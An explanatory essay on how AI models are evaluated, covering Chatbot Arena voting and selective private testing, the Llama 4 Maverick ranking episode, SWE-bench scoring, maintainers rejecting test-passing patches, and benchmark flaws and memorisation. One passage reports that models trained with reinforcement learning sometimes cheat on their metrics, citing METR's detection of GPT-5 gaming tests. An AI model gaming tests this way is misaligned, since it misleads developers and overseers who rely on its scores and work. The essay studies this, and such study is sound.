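Chatbot Arena began as a project at the University of California, Berkeley, and a company called LMArena now runs it. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. A statistical method, the Bradley–Terry model, converts the votes into ratings like those of chess players. It assumes that

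chance that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) ÷ 400)).

Suppose A wins 640 of 1,000 votes against B, with no ties. The gap in ratings that fits this result is

400 × log₁₀(640 ÷ 360) = 100 points.

If B's rating is 1,200, A's is 1,300. If B beats a third model, C, by the same margin, C gets 1,100, and the formula predicts that A would win 76% of votes against C. Real votes rarely fit this neatly, so the program computes the ratings that best fit all of them.

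Visitors bring new questions every day, so it is hard for a company to prepare answers in advance. But visitors vote for the answer they like and may not check whether it is right. Someone who asks for a summary of a long contract could easily prefer the clearer of two summaries without noticing that it leaves out a penalty clause.

### Private testing and selective publication

Companies can test unreleased versions of a model on Chatbot Arena without publishing the scores, so a company could test several versions and publish only the score of the one it preferred. Singh and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta, Google and Amazon had benefited most from this during the study period. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released its Llama 4 models.

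Singh and colleagues argue that testing many versions of a model and reporting only the best score inflates ratings, because the best score is partly luck. In their simulation, testing 10 versions raised the highest score by about 100 points. They also entered several private versions on the real site and found that copies of the same model could get different scores.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes the size of the effect. LMArena says the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores unrelated to the site. Its own analysis found an advantage of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which shrinks towards zero as new votes come in. It also noted that the two copies had scored 1,069 and 1,054, with margins of error of about 20 points or more, so chance could explain the difference.

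The two estimates imply very different win rates. A model with a 100-point lead wins 64% of the votes, while one with an 11-point lead wins less than 52%.

A rough calculation supports LMArena on the narrow question of luck. With 3,000 votes between evenly matched models, a rating has a standard error of about 6 points, so the luckiest of 50 equally good versions would look about 14 points better than it is. For luck alone to add 100 points to the luckiest of 10 versions, the standard error would have to be about 65 points.

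But a company has little reason to test 27 identical versions. If some are chattier or more detailed than others and the company releases the one that voters like best, its rating may rise by much more than 14 points, and new voters will confirm the gain. LMArena considers this a benefit because it helps companies find their best model. Choosing a model this way is tuning to the metric, not overfitting to the test set, and it helps users only if they want what the voters want. As with metric interference in machine translation, the company also advertises its model with the same measure it used to choose it.

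Singh and colleagues also complained that LMArena unfairly let a small group of preferred companies test many versions of a model under an undisclosed policy. LMArena replied that its policy had been public since March 2024, that any company could test as many versions as the site had room for, and that it had helped Cohere test nine models since January 2025. Both sides had a stake in the dispute, since some of the paper's authors worked at Cohere's research lab and LMArena was defending its own site. LMArena promised to state explicitly that every company may test several versions, which suggests that its rules could have been clearer.

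LMArena also rejected a claim that training on data from the site could improve performance there by 112%. The experiment behind the figure used Arena-Hard, a fixed set of 500 questions with a language model as the judge. A gain on Arena-Hard suggests that the data helps a company tune to questions of this kind, but it doesn't show how many points the company would gain with human voters.

LMArena also planned to label a released model's score "provisional" if the company had tested more than 10 versions in parallel. The label would stay until the model had collected 2,000 new votes. This should reduce the effect of luck on the score, much as the hidden half of the Netflix ratings did. It would not correct for a preference for pleasant answers over correct ones, because the new voters would share that preference.

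### The two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025, Meta released the Llama 4 models for anyone to download. One of them, Maverick, went straight to second place on Chatbot Arena, but the version ranked there was an experimental one that Meta had optimised for conversation and had not released. Meta's announcement mentioned the difference, though not prominently enough for many readers to notice. LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, changed its policy and said Meta should have made the difference clearer. The released version ranked about 30 places lower when LMArena added it.

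Maverick is the clearest case of a company tuning for a leaderboard. Entering one version and releasing another can be harmless if users know which one they are getting, but people who chose Maverick for its rank would have downloaded a different version from the one that was ranked.

The episode is weaker evidence about the quality of the experimental version. Voters liked it, and some users might have liked using it for conversation. The drop of 30 places also does not mean that the released version was worse for other work, such as writing code, since Meta had not optimised it for these voters.

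### How SWE-bench scores a fix

Code looks easier to score than conversation because a computer can run it. SWE-bench, released in 2023, uses real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Each problem pairs an issue, which is a bug report or feature request, with the code change that a person wrote to resolve it.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains how SWE-bench Verified is scored. The model gets the text of an issue and the code from before the fix, then writes a change to the code, called a patch. The benchmark applies the patch and runs two sets of tests that the model hasn't seen. One set fails on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed. The other passes on the old code and should still pass, which checks that the patch hasn't broken anything. A problem counts as solved only if every test passes, and the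 model's score is the share of problems it solves.

One of the problems comes from Django, a popular tool for building websites. Django accepted usernames that ended in an invisible line break. The human fix changed a few characters in the pattern that usernames have to match. A suitable test would submit a username ending in a line break and check that Django rejects it, while older tests would check that ordinary usernames still work. A model could pass by correcting the pattern or by adding a second check somewhere else instead. Website users wouldn't notice the difference, but Django's maintainers might well object to having two rules to keep consistent.

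OpenAI found that many of the original SWE-bench problems were vague or had unfair tests. In 2024, it had three software engineers review each of 1,699 problems and published the 500 that passed as SWE-bench Verified. Companies soon reported their scores on it whenever they launched a model. The Decoder describes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and many Chinese developers as competing for small leads.

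### Whether maintainers would accept the code

METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI systems, has twice asked people to review code that models wrote. In a small study in 2025, its own staff examined one model's work on 18 large tasks, for which the human solutions changed more than 500 lines of code on average. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that performance was substantially lower when people judged the work as a whole instead of running tests on it.

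For a larger study, METR (2026) recruited four active maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project's code. They worked on scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 patches by five models, the latest from September 2025, covering 95 of the benchmark's 500 problems. METR's counts for each model add up to 265 patches that had passed the tests. The maintainers said whether they would merge each patch into the project, and gave a reason if they would not.

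Maintainers can be inconsistent or fussy, so METR also gave them 47 human patches that the projects had merged in the past, without saying which these were. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them, so METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68. A model with 34% of its patches accepted would get an adjusted score of 50%.

After this adjustment, the models scored on average 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than on the tests (standard error 2.7 points). Without it, the gap was 35 points. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

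Some of the rejected patches were untidy or ignored the project's conventions, which a developer might fix in a few minutes. Others broke code elsewhere or didn't solve the original problem, even though they passed every test. The second kind is much more dangerous for someone using these models at work, because they might not look closely at a patch that passes its tests.

METR also expressed the results as time horizons. A model's time horizon is the task length, measured by how long a person would need, at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. METR estimates it by fitting a curve that predicts success from task length and finding where the curve crosses 50%.

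| Model | Time horizon by tests | Time horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

GPT-5 ranks second on the tests but ties for last in the judgment of the maintainers, who found its code quality substantially worse than that of Anthropic's Claude models. In image recognition, rankings carried over to new data better than scores did, but here even the ranking changed when maintainers judged the code. METR warns that the individual figures are rough, because the problems in SWE-bench Verified don't vary much in length and the curve has to be extrapolated beyond them. The large gap between the two columns is more reliable.

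Whether the gap is growing is less certain. Acceptance by maintainers rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores, but with a standard error of 5.5 points. When METR counted only models that were the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is no evidence of a difference. On scikit-learn alone, the gap was narrowing.

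The study's setup probably put the models at a disadvantage, because each had a single attempt, while a human developer usually gets comments from a maintainer and tries again. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems, and doesn't claim the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. But METR made the review more lenient by telling the maintainers to ignore the usual requirement that a patch include its own tests. The maintainers also worked without the automatic checks they normally rely on.

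METR also assumed that maintainers would have rejected every patch that failed the tests. In a check of 27 issues, it found one where the tests had rejected a valid patch. OpenAI's February 2026 audit of the benchmark suggests that this happens more often on harder problems. If so, the true gap is somewhat smaller than 24 points.

### Whether tuning caused the gap

The maintainers' verdicts don't show why the models wrote code that passed tests but wasn't fit to merge. Tuning to SWE-bench could be the cause, since the benchmark doesn't reward tidy code, but a model never tuned to it could also make the same mistakes, as junior programmers do.

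There is some evidence that companies tuned for SWE-bench Verified as well as reporting scores on it. Reiter (2025), a computer scientist who writes about evaluation, describes how another researcher, Alejandro Cuadron, ran OpenAI's model o1 on the benchmark and got a much lower score than OpenAI had reported. In Reiter's account, OpenAI had changed the set-up in a way that it could perhaps justify but that made comparison with other companies' scores meaningless.

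METR noticed a milder form of the same thing. The test runs it used, from the independent research group Epoch AI, tended to produce lower scores than the companies announced. METR suggests that the companies may have fitted their harness, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, more closely to the benchmark. This is ordinary tuning, and a better harness can also help customers if they get to use it.

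Training is a more important way for companies to tune to a metric. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many solutions and learns from the ones that succeed, which requires a quick and reliable way to tell success from failure. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics. It notes that companies had explicitly targeted these areas and that a computer can easily check the answers. A company that rewards a model for passing tests is tuning to a metric very like SWE-bench's, even if it isn't targeting that benchmark.

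Models trained this way sometimes exploit the metric without being instructed to. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) mentions that an automatic review of GPT-5's reasoning detected many cases of cheating. METR now searches its test runs for such cases and has people check suspicious runs before it publishes a result. A company could therefore get an inflated score without anyone there intending it.

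None of this measures how much of the 24-point gap is due to tuning. To find out, someone would have to train two otherwise identical models, one rewarded for passing tests and one rewarded by maintainers, and show both models' patches to new maintainers. The companies could run this experiment, but it would be very expensive for outsiders.

### Why OpenAI abandoned two coding benchmarks

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to limitations of the models or flaws in the benchmark.

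OpenAI took 138 problems that its model o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six engineers review each one. They found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required details that the issue never mentioned. One test, for example, required a function named "get_annotation", so a correct solution that used any other name would fail. In another 26, the tests checked for features that the issue didn't describe, and the remaining seven had other faults.

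The 82 faulty problems make up 16.4% of the benchmark, and the true share could be higher because nobody re-examined 362 of the problems. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that 5% to 10% of the problems were flawed. A model that solved every sound problem and none of the faulty ones would score at most 83.6%, so by early 2026 the best models could raise their scores very little by solving more sound problems.

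Models could still gain from memorized training data, because the projects in SWE-bench are public and companies train their models on public code. OpenAI used GPT-5 to probe its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each problem. All three could reproduce the human fix or exact details of the issue for at least some problems. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the issue alone. Those problems account for 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the total improvement over the previous six months.

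This resembles overfitting to the test set, because memorizing the fix for an old bug does not help a model fix a new one. But it could have happened without anyone intending it, since the answers were on the internet and a company would have had to make an effort to keep them out of its training data.

The Decoder suggests that OpenAI may also have had a strategic reason for its advice, since leaked benchmark answers can inflate rivals' scores. That may be true, but OpenAI found that its own model, among others, had memorized answers, and it published examples that others can check.

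OpenAI recommended replacing SWE-bench Verified with SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark from Scale AI. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes 731 public tasks in four programming languages, compared with 500 in Python alone for SWE-bench Verified. Developers were switching to the new benchmark, and the Center did the same for its dashboard.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published later in 2026, reports that the best score on the replacement benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited the tasks and estimated that about 30% were broken. An automatic review with a final human judgment found 200 broken tasks, and a separate group of engineers found 249.

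These figures make the top score hard to trust as a measure of skill. If 200 tasks were broken, only 72.6% were sound, so a model that scored 80.3% must have passed broken tasks worth at least 7.7 points. By the engineers' count, the minimum is 14.4 points. A model can pass a broken task without cheating, for instance by guessing what an unclear request meant. Some tests were also so weak that an incomplete solution could pass.

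OpenAI withdrew its recommendation without naming another public benchmark as a replacement. It called for new ones that experienced developers write specifically for testing models. By late 2026, OpenAI had stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified and had told developers to examine SWE-bench Pro results carefully, but SWE-bench Pro was still a common way to compare companies. Unlike a shared task, where every team has to accept the official metric, these comparisons have no organiser, so a company that dislikes a benchmark can stop reporting it and choose another.

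### Usefulness as scores rose

The models became more helpful at work, which should not have happened if companies had improved only their scores. In early 2025, when the best models could solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified, METR found that open-source developers worked more slowly when they used AI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that the company's researchers were using coding agents (models that can carry out a task in many steps with tools) throughout the day, contributing code faster and running more experiments. The agents were also taking on more complex tasks and succeeding more often.

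OpenAI sells these agents, and more code isn't necessarily better code. But its researchers presumably wouldn't keep giving work to agents that wasted their time. There is also some evidence from outside OpenAI, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) mentions a November 2026 METR study that found AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic.

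OpenAI's next report, in November, was less flattering and therefore easier to trust. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a finished model). An assistant that finishes nearly half of these research tasks alone is useful, but this performance is well below what the benchmarks would suggest.

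The benchmark figures for the same month come from METR's report on public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). On METR's tasks, which were mostly software, time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, these models usually matched or beat the skilled people who had tried them.

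A 27-hour horizon seems hard to reconcile with agents that fail more than half of tasks lasting two to four hours. METR's tasks are self-contained and clearly specified, while OpenAI's employees hand over work that depends on earlier conversations, existing code and unstated preferences. METR also times people who are new to a task. Someone who knows the project would be quicker, so a job that takes an OpenAI researcher three hours might take METR's testers a day. That would explain only part of the discrepancy, because a day is still less than 27 hours.

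*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the length of tasks on which agents succeed 80% of the time inside OpenAI and Google with the length that benchmark scores would predict for the same models. The predictions are 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. Naam had to estimate the predicted lengths from a different index of benchmark scores, so the exact multiples deserve little weight.

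Errors in METR's timing of people are unlikely to account for a gap of that size. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people's times would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The speed of progress on these tasks is therefore better established than the length of the horizons, and neither figure applies directly to office work.

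METR's November report also included work that no program can score. In one exercise, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers judged the designs as they would a colleague's. According to Newsroom America, which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*, the researchers considered none of them useful. In another exercise, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

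The models were also improving at this work. METR rated recent ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, although reaching the bar evidently didn't make a design useful. Companies can't easily train a model on tasks like these by rewarding it for passing a test, so progress on them is some evidence of a more general gain in ability. Such progress is also much harder to track, and Matt Putz, who co-wrote the report, expects that trends will remain difficult to establish.
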